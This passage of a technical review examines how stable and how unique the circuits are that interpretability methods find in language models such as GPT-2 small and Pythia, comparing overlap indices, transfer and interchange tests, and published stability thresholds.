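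The ACC++ circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M. The split in GPT-2 small was clean, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended somewhat to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters contained both orders. The choice of corruption can't explain these clusters, because ACC++ uses no corrupted prompts. A quirk of gradient-based scoring could still explain them, since ACC++ ranks contributions by integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does with edges.

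Franco and colleagues also described what differed in GPT-2 small. Head 9 in layer 9 (counting both from zero) helps to copy the right name to the output in both cases, but it receives different signals. In a typical BABA circuit, four heads mark the correct name as the second item of a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. This can't work in ABBA, where the correct name is the first item, so the head responds to vaguer cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are suggestive at best, because a language model wrote them and they come from only one representative circuit per cluster. The evidence that the signals differ is firmer, since it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

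The clusters depend on what counts as a component. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their nodes, by their edges and by edge-channel pairs (GPT-2 small has 658,944 of these). The templates separated better with each finer unit. Two prompts can therefore use mostly the same heads and blocks but pass different information between those components, so a study that compares only heads and blocks may report more stability than one that compares edges.

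### Circuits for variants of a task

Circuits found from single prompts might differ only because each depends on one example. Rai and colleagues avoided this by using 600 prompts to find one circuit for each variant of a task. They built 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must say what one of them contains. They used EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks each model could do.

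The mean Jaccard index between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and what changed. Every circuit contains about 5% of the edges, so these figures can be converted to approximate Kuncheva values.

| What changed | Example | Mean Jaccard | Kuncheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Active to passive, or asking about a different box | 0.53–0.60 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Complexity | Two people to three | 0.36–0.66 | 0.50–0.78 |
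| Subject matter | Names to letters, as in "Person X" | 0.30–0.52 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Nothing (two halves of one variant's data) | | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Random sets of edges | | 0.03 | 0 |

Circuits found on prompts with different syntax overlapped about as much as circuits found on two halves of the same data. Changing the subject matter lowered the overlap much more, particularly for IOI in GPT-2 small, where replacing names with letters reduced the Jaccard index to 0.30. However, the single split-half figure of 0.58 is a weak benchmark for so many models and tasks. Each half also has fewer prompts than a full variant, so two full-sized samples of the same variant would probably overlap more. Circuits may therefore be less stable under changes of syntax than they appear.

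Rai and colleagues ran discovery only once per variant, so they can't tell whether the difference between any particular pair of circuits is real or sampling noise. But they found a steady trend, which is harder to attribute to noise, in Qwen2.5-7B on an entity-binding test where each prompt lists eight boxes and asks about one of them. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76 (Kuncheva 0.74 to 0.86). The index fell as the positions moved apart, to 0.41 (Kuncheva 0.56) between the first and the eighth.

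The circuits also performed worse on each other's prompts the farther apart their positions were. On prompts about the eighth position, the first position's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth position's own circuit.

Of the 136 pairs of variants, there were 43 in which both circuits worked on the other's prompts, 86 in which only one did, and 7 in which neither did. The test is fairly strict, since it counts a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness falls below the native circuit's by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts. The median allowance was 5.6 percentage points. In the seven pairs where both transfers failed, the shortfalls ranged from 6 to 54 points, so a failure can be slight or serious.

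Structural overlap predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all.

The results for name order in GPT-2 small help to interpret the two clusters that Franco and colleagues found. On BABA prompts, the BABA circuit had a faithfulness of 0.85 and the ABBA circuit only 0.52. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit did nearly as well as the ABBA circuit, at 0.55 against 0.59. Using the circuit from the other name order therefore lowered faithfulness mainly on BABA prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B the two circuits were nearly interchangeable, which supports the finding that sensitivity to name order varies by model.

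### How can paraphrased circuits overlap by 0.80 and templates by almost nothing?

Wu and colleagues present their template experiment as an explanation for a result they attribute to Méloux and colleagues, that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. The published averages don't fit that description, since paraphrasing had the highest overlap of the three tests. The two studies therefore seem at first to contradict each other.

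However, they don't measure the same thing. The near-zero overlap is for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues have no paraphrase results for that task in any model. If the three missing results had all been zero, the overall average would have been 0.50 instead of 0.80. Near-zero overlap also isn't typical of single prompts from different templates. In the two ordinary code models that Wu and colleagues compared with weight-sparse ones, the mean Jaccard index across templates was between 0.37 and 0.42. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of edges, so this corresponds to a Kuncheva index of roughly 0.51 to 0.57.

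A fairer comparison uses IOI in GPT-2 small, which all four studies tested:

| Study | Each circuit comes from | Circuit size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | A dataset | About 20 edges on the original data | 0.89 between paraphrases, 0.67 between resamples |
| Rai and colleagues | 600 prompts of one variant | About 1,600 edges | 0.57 for syntax, 0.54 for complexity, 0.30 for names to letters |
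| Wu and colleagues | One prompt | Up to 6,000 edges | Circuits differ by template |
| Franco and colleagues | One prompt | 154 edges on average | Two clusters, by name order |

The studies still disagree here, but less. Several differences between them could explain this, and researchers have tested some of these more directly than others.

**Averaging over mixed prompts.** Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including that of Méloux and colleagues, usually mixed several templates in each dataset. Suppose two templates each depend on a separate set of 200 edges, and each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. Two prompts from different templates then have circuits with a Jaccard index of 0. But if two datasets each contain 60% of the first template and 40% of the second, the first template's edges average 0.6 in both datasets and the second's average 0.4. Keeping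 the top 400 edges gives the same circuit for both datasets, so the index is 1. Keeping the top 200 also gives an index of 1, although the circuit then omits every edge the second template needs.

This kind of stability depends on keeping the mixture of templates fixed. If the second dataset instead had 40% of the first template and 60% of the second, the two 200-edge circuits would share no edges. With an even mixture, all 400 edges would tie, and breaking the ties at random would give an index of about 0.33.

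Rai and colleagues tested whether discovery methods merge mechanisms in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 for faithfulness on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit discovered on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the dedicated circuits did, so the researchers could not have told from these scores that it combined two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding and 2% in neither.

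Circuits can merge even when the tasks aren't mixed equally. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion in GPT-2 small, the circuit did 88% as well on IOI as a dedicated one once IOI made up 30% of the prompts. But circuits don't always merge. With plain EAP, the equal mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

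It is therefore well established that a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. This may explain the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, but that is conjecture, because Rai and colleagues mixed different tasks, not different wordings, and didn't measure how much mixed circuits vary between samples.

Averaging over a dataset removes much of the variation between prompts that a single prompt's circuit retains. With exact patching, if an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, its standard error over 600 prompts is 2% of the mean. Averaging should therefore raise the overlap between dataset circuits whether or not the templates share a mechanism.

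Noise from single prompts can't be the main reason for the template groups, though. Wu and colleagues found that circuits from the same template were highly similar in most cases, even though each circuit came from a single prompt. The results of Rai and colleagues also support this, since differences between variants remained after averaging over 600 prompts. No one has tested how much of the gap between 0.89 and the template clusters in GPT-2 small would disappear if both studies used datasets of equal size.

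A light paraphrase should change a circuit less than a new sentence structure. The trend across positions in entity binding supports this within one task and model. So does the finding by Feldhus and colleagues that, in models that rate texts, renaming field labels disturbs circuits more than rewording the instruction alone. Token frequency can also matter, even when the form of the prompt stays the same.

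Applying this to the conflict between the studies is more speculative. Méloux and colleagues do not report how far their paraphrases depart from the originals, whereas Wu and colleagues' agreement templates change the grammar and sometimes the position of the deciding noun. The second kind of change would plausibly have a larger effect, but nobody has run both sets of prompts through the same procedure.

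The size of a change to a prompt's text is also a poor guide to how much the circuit changes. Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, and found that the prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Swapping two names therefore changed the circuit more than translating the whole sentence into Spanish, French or Portuguese. Within each name order, more closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and the languages' genetic distance was 0.88, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

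**Circuit size.** The IOI circuits in the table range from about 20 to 6,000 edges. The strongest edges may be common to many wordings while the weaker ones are specific to a template, which would make small circuits look more stable. Large circuits could instead look more stable because they overlap more by chance, with a Jaccard index of about 0.10 for 6,000-edge circuits. None of the four studies tests the effect of size by comparing paraphrases and templates over the same range of sizes.

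One experiment could separate most of these explanations. For a single model and task, researchers would find circuits from single prompts, from datasets with one template each, and from datasets with a fixed mixture of templates, all at the same k. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small is the obvious place to start. If mixing templates makes circuits look stable, circuits from the two template groups should barely overlap, while circuits from two mixed datasets should agree closely. If single prompts exaggerate the differences, the overlap between the two groups should rise once each circuit comes from several hundred prompts.

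## Can circuits with different parts be the same mechanism?

Low overlap between runs may be harmless if the network has several ways of doing the same job, like the parallel pathways and backup heads described earlier. A pruning method then keeps one and discards the rest, and which one it keeps depends on small differences between samples. Every resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour, so on this argument the mechanism is the same each time.

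The last step is the weak one because two circuits can give the same answers by different computations, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms. Showing that they are the same mechanism therefore requires both equal performance and evidence that their differing parts are interchangeable or carry out the same steps.

### Counting every perfect circuit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the bootstrap experiments, shows that several circuits can fit equally well. The group used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 got every answer right.

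These circuits may compute XOR in different ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both define XOR but require different intermediate results. For each perfect circuit, the researchers found an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, so even a fixed circuit did not determine the algorithm.

Sampling noise can't explain this result, since the search tested every candidate in one fixed network on the same data. But the count of 85 may overstate the number of real alternatives. The paper's definition of a circuit requires a path from input to output but doesn't require every part to be necessary, so adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit would seem to create another circuit. Preferring smaller circuits didn't single out one explanation.

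In networks trained on a single logic gate, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. The number fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of why there are so many. Language models have far more neurons but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many circuits to expect in them.

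### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in language models. They use the term "phantom specialization" for differences in circuit structure without a matching difference in function. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a sixth word to copy, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with other words from the same frequency band. All the words are lowercase single tokens, and the lists for the four bands match in word length. The four larger Pythia models copy correctly at least 93% of the time in every band, but Pythia-70m does so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

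The table shows how much the ACDC circuits overlap. In each pair of figures, the first is for circuits from the same condition and the second is for circuits from different conditions. The Kuncheva values are approximate because they are calculated as if all of a model's circuits were the same size.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance Jaccard | Jaccard, same / different | Kuncheva, same / different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
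| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 / 0.557 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 / 0.430 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 / 0.465 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.385 / 0.366 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

All these circuits are far more alike than random ones, but even circuits from the same band differ considerably. Circuits from different bands overlap only slightly less, so most of the difference is unrelated to word frequency and appears whenever ACDC runs on a new sample.

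Agreement across three same-band draws looks worse. Of the edges selected in at least one draw, 68–73% were selected in all three for Pythia-70m, but only 21–27% for Pythia-1.4b. These percentages understate how similar the circuits are, because each extra draw can add edges to the total and remove edges from the shared set.

### Do the circuits need their unshared edges?

To find out which edges matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions' circuits include each edge (its sharing count). Edges with a count of five form the core. The researchers ran the core alone, with corrupted activations on all other edges.

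| Model | Core's share of a circuit | Accuracy, full circuit | Accuracy, core alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 74% | 42% | 30% |
| Pythia-160m | 51% | 92% | 62% |
| Pythia-410m | 36% | 96% | 51% |
| Pythia-1b | 39% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 27% | 88% | 12% |

The core does badly in the largest model. But keeping every edge that appears in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in all four models above 70M, so the edges that appear in only one or two conditions can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Edges that appear in only one condition are also unstable, since about 90% of them appeared in just one of the three draws.

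This fits the redundancy argument, but noise alone could also produce a weak core and a strong majority set. Suppose the model has only one route, and ACDC keeps each useful edge in nine runs out of ten. A given useful edge will be in all five circuits 59% of the time and in at least three of them 99% of the time, so the strict core will lose many useful edges while the majority set loses almost none. Suppose instead that two edges are interchangeable and each run keeps exactly one of them. One of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the majority set always contains one, while the core usually contains neither.

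The table of runs could help distinguish edges that are alternatives from edges that vary only because of noise. If two edges are alternatives, runs that include one should tend to leave out the other, so their columns should be negatively correlated. Noise alone should not produce this correlation. Fifteen circuits per model are too few to test every pair of edges, but they might be enough to test a short list of pairs chosen in advance, such as edges that feed the same head.

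Some evidence suggests that the model has no complete spare copy of the mechanism. Disabling a whole circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.4% for the others. Any alternative route must therefore share edges with the circuit, unless the corrupted signals also disrupted a separate route that would otherwise have worked.

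The best evidence that the circuits share a mechanism is that the core includes every induction head in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. Induction heads are part of the known mechanism by which transformers copy repeated sequences. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find the current word's earlier occurrence and copy what followed. Heads that mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text are less common in the core, but removing their edges from the circuits still lowered accuracy by 67 percentage points in Pythia-160m and 19 in Pythia-410m.

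### Transfer tests

A transfer test takes a circuit found on one set of inputs and runs it on another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from a different draw of the same band, each circuit's accuracy was 0.99 to 1.02 times its accuracy on its own draw. Each circuit works about as well on new prompts as on its own, so its peculiarities don't limit it to one sample. But the test compares one circuit's accuracy on two sets of prompts, not the computations in two circuits.

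A circuit's score depends heavily on which edges are kept when running it. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any head or block in the circuit, including edges that the method discarded. The core of Pythia-1.4b scores about 97% when run this way, instead of 12%. Two circuits with the same heads but different edges would then look interchangeable, because both would be run with the same edges. A transfer test should keep only the selected edges.

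To test for specialization between bands, the researchers added one band's extra edges to the core and measured how much accuracy rose. Let $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ be the rise on band b′ from adding the edges of band b. With five conditions, the transfer efficiency is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

This measure is 1 if the edges help other bands as much as their own, and far below 1 if they are specialized. It averaged 0.81 in Pythia-70m and 0.93 to 0.97 in the larger models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most three percentage points.

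The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the researchers seem to have added back every edge outside the core. In every model, the rise in accuracy on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the rise is 0.756, and accuracy is 0.124 for the core and 0.879 for the full circuit. If they did add back every edge, the result shows how well whole circuits transfer and doesn't isolate the effect of the edges unique to one band.

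The average also hides a difference between circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the most common words scored 92% on their own band but averaged only 77.5% on the other four conditions, where the circuits found on each condition averaged 87%. Circuits found on rarer words transferred well to common ones, which raised the average. The rare-word circuits are up to 27% larger, so extra edges may explain their advantage, and comparing circuits of equal size would test this. For now, the choice of circuit changes accuracy by about nine percentage points, so some of the specialization in this model is real.

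A circuit's extra edges improved accuracy slightly more on its own band's prompts than on other prompts, with a difference of 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues dismiss this difference because it vanished when they replaced disabled activations with zeros instead of corrupted values. But using zeros reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which left almost no room for a difference.

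Agreement on individual prompts would be stronger evidence than equal averages. In the four larger models, same-band and cross-band circuits agreed on 83–93% of prompts. That sounds high, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Most of the agreement could therefore come from accuracy alone. (Mahale found that circuits from varied settings agree on few individual examples.)

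The study also lacks a positive control, a case where the model is known to use two mechanisms and the tests detect them. The researchers tried a reversed copying task, but the model scored 0% on it. Transfer tests can fail in other settings, as they did between distant positions in the entity-binding experiment by Rai and colleagues. But Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether these tests would have detected two mechanisms for copying.

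### Interchange tests

An interchange test asks whether the model can use an internal signal from one condition in another. The steps are:

1. Run a prompt with common words and store the residual stream at the final position, after some layer.
2. Run a prompt with rare words, and overwrite its residual stream at the same place with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers recompute, and check whether the model now outputs the word that the common-word prompt called for.

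At each model's best layer, this succeeded 96–99% of the time in the four larger models. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.004. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the bands share one mechanism.

The interchange test is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the best layer in Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m was the last one. After that layer, the output depends only on the residual stream at the final position. Overwriting it replaces the answer, however the model arrived at it, so the score is just the model's accuracy on the imported prompts. Consistent with this, Pythia-160m scored 0.962 on the interchange test and 0.959 on ordinary copying. In Pythia-1b and 1.4b, only two layers remained after the swap. These tests show that the models represent a nearly finished answer in a common format,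 but not whether they computed it in the same way.

They also used the full model rather than the pruned circuits. A more informative version would run one circuit, record the output of a head midway through that both circuits share, and insert it at the same head in the other circuit. If the second circuit then gave the first one's answer, that head would at least pass on the same kind of information in both.

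### What more data would change

Sampling noise and true non-uniqueness can both lower overlap, and adding prompts helps tell them apart. With enough prompts, the overlap approaches 1 if the edges near the cut-off have different true scores, but it levels off lower if some are exactly tied. If 160 of a circuit's 200 edges are clear choices and each of the other 40 is chosen at random from its own pair of tied edges, two runs will share 180 edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.82, regardless of the number of prompts.

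Resampling can also fail to reveal redundancy. In the earlier model with two identical pathways, ACDC removes whichever one it tries first. If the search order is fixed, it removes the same pathway every time and returns the same circuit on every sample. The overlap is then perfect, even though another circuit would work just as well. Stability under resampling therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is unique, and checking for alternatives requires varying the search itself.

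| Situation | More prompts per run | A different search order on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edges with different effects, too few prompts | Overlap rises towards 1 | Little change |
| Interchangeable edges with tied scores | Overlap levels off below 1 | The choice can change if order breaks the tie |
| Duplicate routes, pruned in a fixed order | Overlap is already 1 or approaches it | A different circuit that works equally well |

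One can estimate how much disagreement would remain with unlimited data. The earlier calculation for near-ties implies that the unshared part of a circuit shrinks in proportion to the standard error, and so to 1/√n for n prompts. If u(n) is the fraction of each circuit that another run doesn't share, then

$$u(n) \approx a + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where a is the part that more data can't remove. Quadrupling the sample halves the second term, so a = 2u(4n) − u(n). If 30% of edges are unshared with 250 prompts and 20% with 1,000, about 10% would remain unshared however many prompts one used.

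The restaurant and business reviews that Feldhus and colleagues used allow a rough attempt at this calculation. About 63% of the edges in Gemma-3-12B's circuits were unshared when each circuit came from about 72 prompt pairs, and 37% were unshared when each came from 250. With these figures, the formula gives a value for a between 5% and 7%, depending on rounding, which would mean that most of the instability was sampling noise. Two sample sizes are too few to test the formula, and it is least reliable when so much of the circuit changes, but a few more sample sizes would make this a useful test. The copying study compared circuits at only one sample size, so we can't do the same calculation with its overlaps.

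### Different features, similar steering vectors

Circuits with different parts may also match on some quantity that researchers compute from them. *CircuitSteer* uses circuits of learned features to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and a layer's steering vector is the average direction of the circuit's features in that layer.

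The method finds circuits by comparing examples of a behaviour, such as toxic text, with contrasting examples. These results for Gemma-2-2B come from the same two samples as the Jaccard indices reported earlier. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Behaviour | Edge Jaccard | Node Jaccard | Cosine between steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
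| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The vectors are nearly identical, and the effect on behaviour was also similar across the two samples. But some of this agreement is expected because the vectors average many of the same features. If all the features pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine would roughly equal the fraction of features that the two circuits share, which is 0.93 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The shared features are enough to explain the agreement for toxicity. The sycophancy vectors are more similar than we would expect from their shared features alone, which suggests that the features that differ also point in similar directions.

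Another experiment in *CircuitSteer* changed only the contrasting examples, except in the random resplits, which also redrew the examples of the behaviour. It measured the effect as the fall in the average toxicity or sycophancy score.

| Behaviour and change | Edge Jaccard with original | Cosine with original | Effect (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, new contrast from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 (0.167) |
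| Toxicity, contrast with general web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 (0.167) |
| Sycophancy, random resplits | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 (0.070) |
| Sycophancy, new contrast from the same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 (0.070) |

The two sycophancy rows have almost the same edge overlap, but the steering effect survived in one and mostly disappeared in the other. Low overlap can therefore be harmless or serious, and the cosine better distinguished the two cases here. The last row also shows that when the edges differ, the vectors may differ too.

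Even a similar effect is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because steering can work with the wrong features. Vectors built from a random projection instead of the learned features reduced the toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. The random version failed on sycophancy. Interchangeable vectors may be good enough if the only goal is to reduce toxicity, but they don't establish which features produce toxic text.

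### Giving credit for similar components

If some components really are interchangeable, a stability index can take this into account. Sechidis and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, extend the Nogueira index in this way. Let $c_{ij}$ be the similarity of components i and j, from 0 to 1, and let $s_{ij}$ be the covariance of their columns in the table of runs. Then

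$$\hat\Phi_C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, s^0_{ij}}$$

where $s^0_{ij}$ is the covariance expected under random selection. If each component is similar only to itself, this is the ordinary Nogueira index. If two similar components replace each other from run to run, their covariance is negative, which reduces the numerator and raises the score. This is the same negative correlation that would reveal alternative edges in the copying circuits.

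In the earlier example of eight heads, four runs selected {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3} and {1,3,5}, and the Nogueira index was 0.47. Suppose head 4 is a backup for head 3. Every run includes exactly one of the two, so if their similarity is 1, the pair adds no instability and the index rises to 0.72. If their similarity is 0.5, the index is 0.59.

*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) compares pairs of sets instead. Its indices count the shared components, add credit for unshared ones that have a sufficiently similar counterpart in the other set, and correct for chance. The chance level must also include the credit for similar components. Suppose two 20-head circuits share ten heads, and six of the other ten in each have a counterpart, for a total of 16 matches. If random circuits average 4 matches under the same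 rule, the corrected score is (16 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.75. If the rule is so loose that random circuits average 15 matches, the score is 0.20.

For genes, correlated activity is a natural measure of similarity. It would work badly for backup heads, which may do little until the main head fails and so may not correlate with it on ordinary prompts. A substitution test is more direct. If f(C) is circuit C's performance, one could define the similarity of head a to head b as

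$$c_{ab} = \frac{f(C \text{ with } b \text{ in place of } a) - f(C \text{ without } a)}{f(C) - f(C \text{ without } a)}$$

This value is 1 if b and its edges recover everything lost by removing a, and 0 if they make no difference. It can depend on direction, since a backup head might replace the main head in one circuit while the main head fails to replace the backup in another. The lower of the values for the two directions, clipped to between 0 and 1, gives a cautious similarity score.

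The test fails for components that hardly matter. If removing component a does no damage, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. Counting such components as interchangeable because swapping them changes nothing would make all the irrelevant edges in two circuits match, and the noisiest part of each circuit would count as agreement. A component should therefore be eligible to match only if removing it does measurable damage.

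Broad categories are just as risky. In the eight-head example, treating heads 1 to 5 as interchangeable raises the Sechidis index to 1 because every run takes all three of its heads from that group, even though two of those runs share only head 1. Similarly, if all attention heads were treated as interchangeable, and all MLP blocks were too, any method that always selected the same number of each would look perfectly stable. The correction for chance doesn't prevent this, because random circuits vary in how many components they take from each group.

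Researchers should fix the similarity rule before they look at the overlap, and report the overlap scores with and without it. They can also test the rule by applying it to random heads from the same layers and to circuits for unrelated tasks. If these controls match nearly as often as circuits from repeated runs, the rule is too loose to show that the runs found the same mechanism.

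## How much instability is too much for a mechanistic claim?

Suppose 20 of a circuit's 200 edges change whenever a researcher draws new prompts. The claim that the model uses exactly those 200 edges is then hard to defend, but the claim that one particular head copies the answer may still hold. The published cut-offs for stability don't distinguish between these two kinds of claim.

### The published cut-offs

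Méloux and colleagues propose a cut-off of 0.8 specifically for circuits, which the mean Jaccard index should exceed over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. If a circuit falls short, they want researchers to add a warning about its structure. They call the figure tentative, don't derive it from anything, and say a principled threshold would need wider discussion.

The 0.5 cut-off for the Kuncheva index began as a way to decide which features to give the user after repeated runs of a feature search. Kuncheva ran the search ten times on each of ten data sets. She could then either combine the ten rankings or take the single run with the lowest error. Combining tended to work better when the index was at least 0.5, and the best single run tended to work better below that. The pattern held in eight of the ten data sets, but she seems to have noticed the boundary in the same results that she used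 to support it. She calls scores of 0.5 and above "high" but warns that it would be premature to generalise. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery from Transcriptome Profiles* (Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza, 2021) cites her for the rule that stability is high above 0.5, but leaves out the warning.

Nogueira and colleagues' index equals Fleiss' kappa, so they borrow a medical statistics scale from Fleiss and his co-authors. On this scale, agreement is poor below 0.40, intermediate to good from 0.40 to 0.75, and excellent above 0.75. They use these bands to choose three test cases for their simulations but don't test whether 0.75 is high enough for any particular purpose. *FSDEM* (2024), a later paper on feature selection, describes scores above 0.75 as "nearly perfectly stable", although two 200-edge circuits scoring 0.75 would each have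 about 50 edges the other lacks.

*ALICE* (2024) gives another scale for kappa from medical statistics, by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. A score of 0.3 is therefore fair on this scale but poor on the earlier one.

For very sparse circuits of equal size, all these cut-offs can go on one scale:

| Cut-off | Kuncheva or Nogueira index | Jaccard index | Edges in common, out of 200 |
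|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues, "stable" | 0.89 | 0.80 | 178 |
| Landis and Koch, "almost perfect" | 0.81 | 0.68 | 162 |
| Fleiss, "excellent" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 150 |
| Kuncheva, "high" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Fleiss, "poor" below this | 0.40 | 0.25 | 80 |

One result can easily pass some of these standards and fail others. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.67 under bootstrap resampling, which corresponds to a Kuncheva index of about 0.8. That is high by Kuncheva's standard and excellent by Fleiss's, but not stable by the standard of Méloux and colleagues. The reverse can happen when circuits contain most of the candidates, as in the earlier ten-head example, where the nine-head circuits pass the Jaccard cut-off but not Kuncheva's.

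The 0.8 threshold is also stricter for small circuits. Two different seven-edge circuits can score at most 0.75, so the mean across pairs can exceed 0.8 only if more than a fifth of the pairs are identical. With 200-edge circuits, every pair could differ by 20 edges and the mean would still exceed 0.8.

None of these cut-offs is based on how much stability a particular claim requires. A doctor might reasonably set the acceptable kappa by asking how often two colleagues can disagree before patients come to harm. The equivalent for a circuit is to ask which changes between runs would make the claim about it false.

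### Which changes would refute which claim

| Claim | Refuted if | Can still hold if |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is these exact edges | New samples return other edges | The same edges come back in a different order |
| This head takes part | Runs often omit the head, or disabling it has no effect on new prompts | Other heads come and go |
| Early layers do it | The selected components shift to later layers | Early components replace one another |
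| This subset suffices | The subset fails on new prompts | Other runs find other subsets that work |
| Editing these parts changes the behaviour | The edit has no effect on new prompts | Other runs select other parts |

The strictest claim is that the circuit consists of exactly these edges, and even excellent overlap between runs doesn't establish it. Suppose that each of 200 edges has a 99% chance of selection in any run, independently of the others, and that random edges replace the few that are missed. Two runs would have a Jaccard index of about 0.96, yet only 13% of runs would include all 200 edges. A researcher who wants to publish a list of edges therefore has to say how many of them may be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues varied both the prompts and the method for the greater-than task, only four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about the whole list fails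 in that case, though it would be much easier to defend a claim about one of those four edges.

The claim that **a head takes part in a circuit** depends on how often runs select that head, and the rest of the circuit can change freely. In Pythia-1.4b, copying circuits from the same frequency band had a Jaccard index of only 0.385. Even so, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core shared by all five conditions. Some of this stability is expected, because a head has many edges and needs to keep only one to stay in a circuit. But in every model above 70M parameters, heads with this pattern were significantly more likely than other heads to be in the core, and the number of edges per head is unlikely to fully explain that difference.

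The number of runs and the range of settings both limit how strong a mechanistic claim can be. If 20 independent runs all select a head, its true inclusion frequency could still be as low as 86% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). *CIRCUS* (2026) calculates how often each edge appears across a family of analysis settings, and notes that the frequency applies only to that family. Selection doesn't prove that a head does anything, so researchers still need to disable it and measure the effect.

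Edge overlap is almost useless for testing the claim that a model's early layers perform a task. Two circuits could both lie entirely in the first four layers and have no edges in common, and the claim would hold for both. Overlap can also be high when the claim holds for only one of the circuits. Suppose a 200-edge circuit has 102 edges in early layers and 98 in late ones. If a second run replaces 22 of the early edges with late ones, the Jaccard index is 0.80, but most of the edges are now in late layers. It makes more sense to calculate the share of each circuit's edges that lies in the early layers and see how much that share varies.

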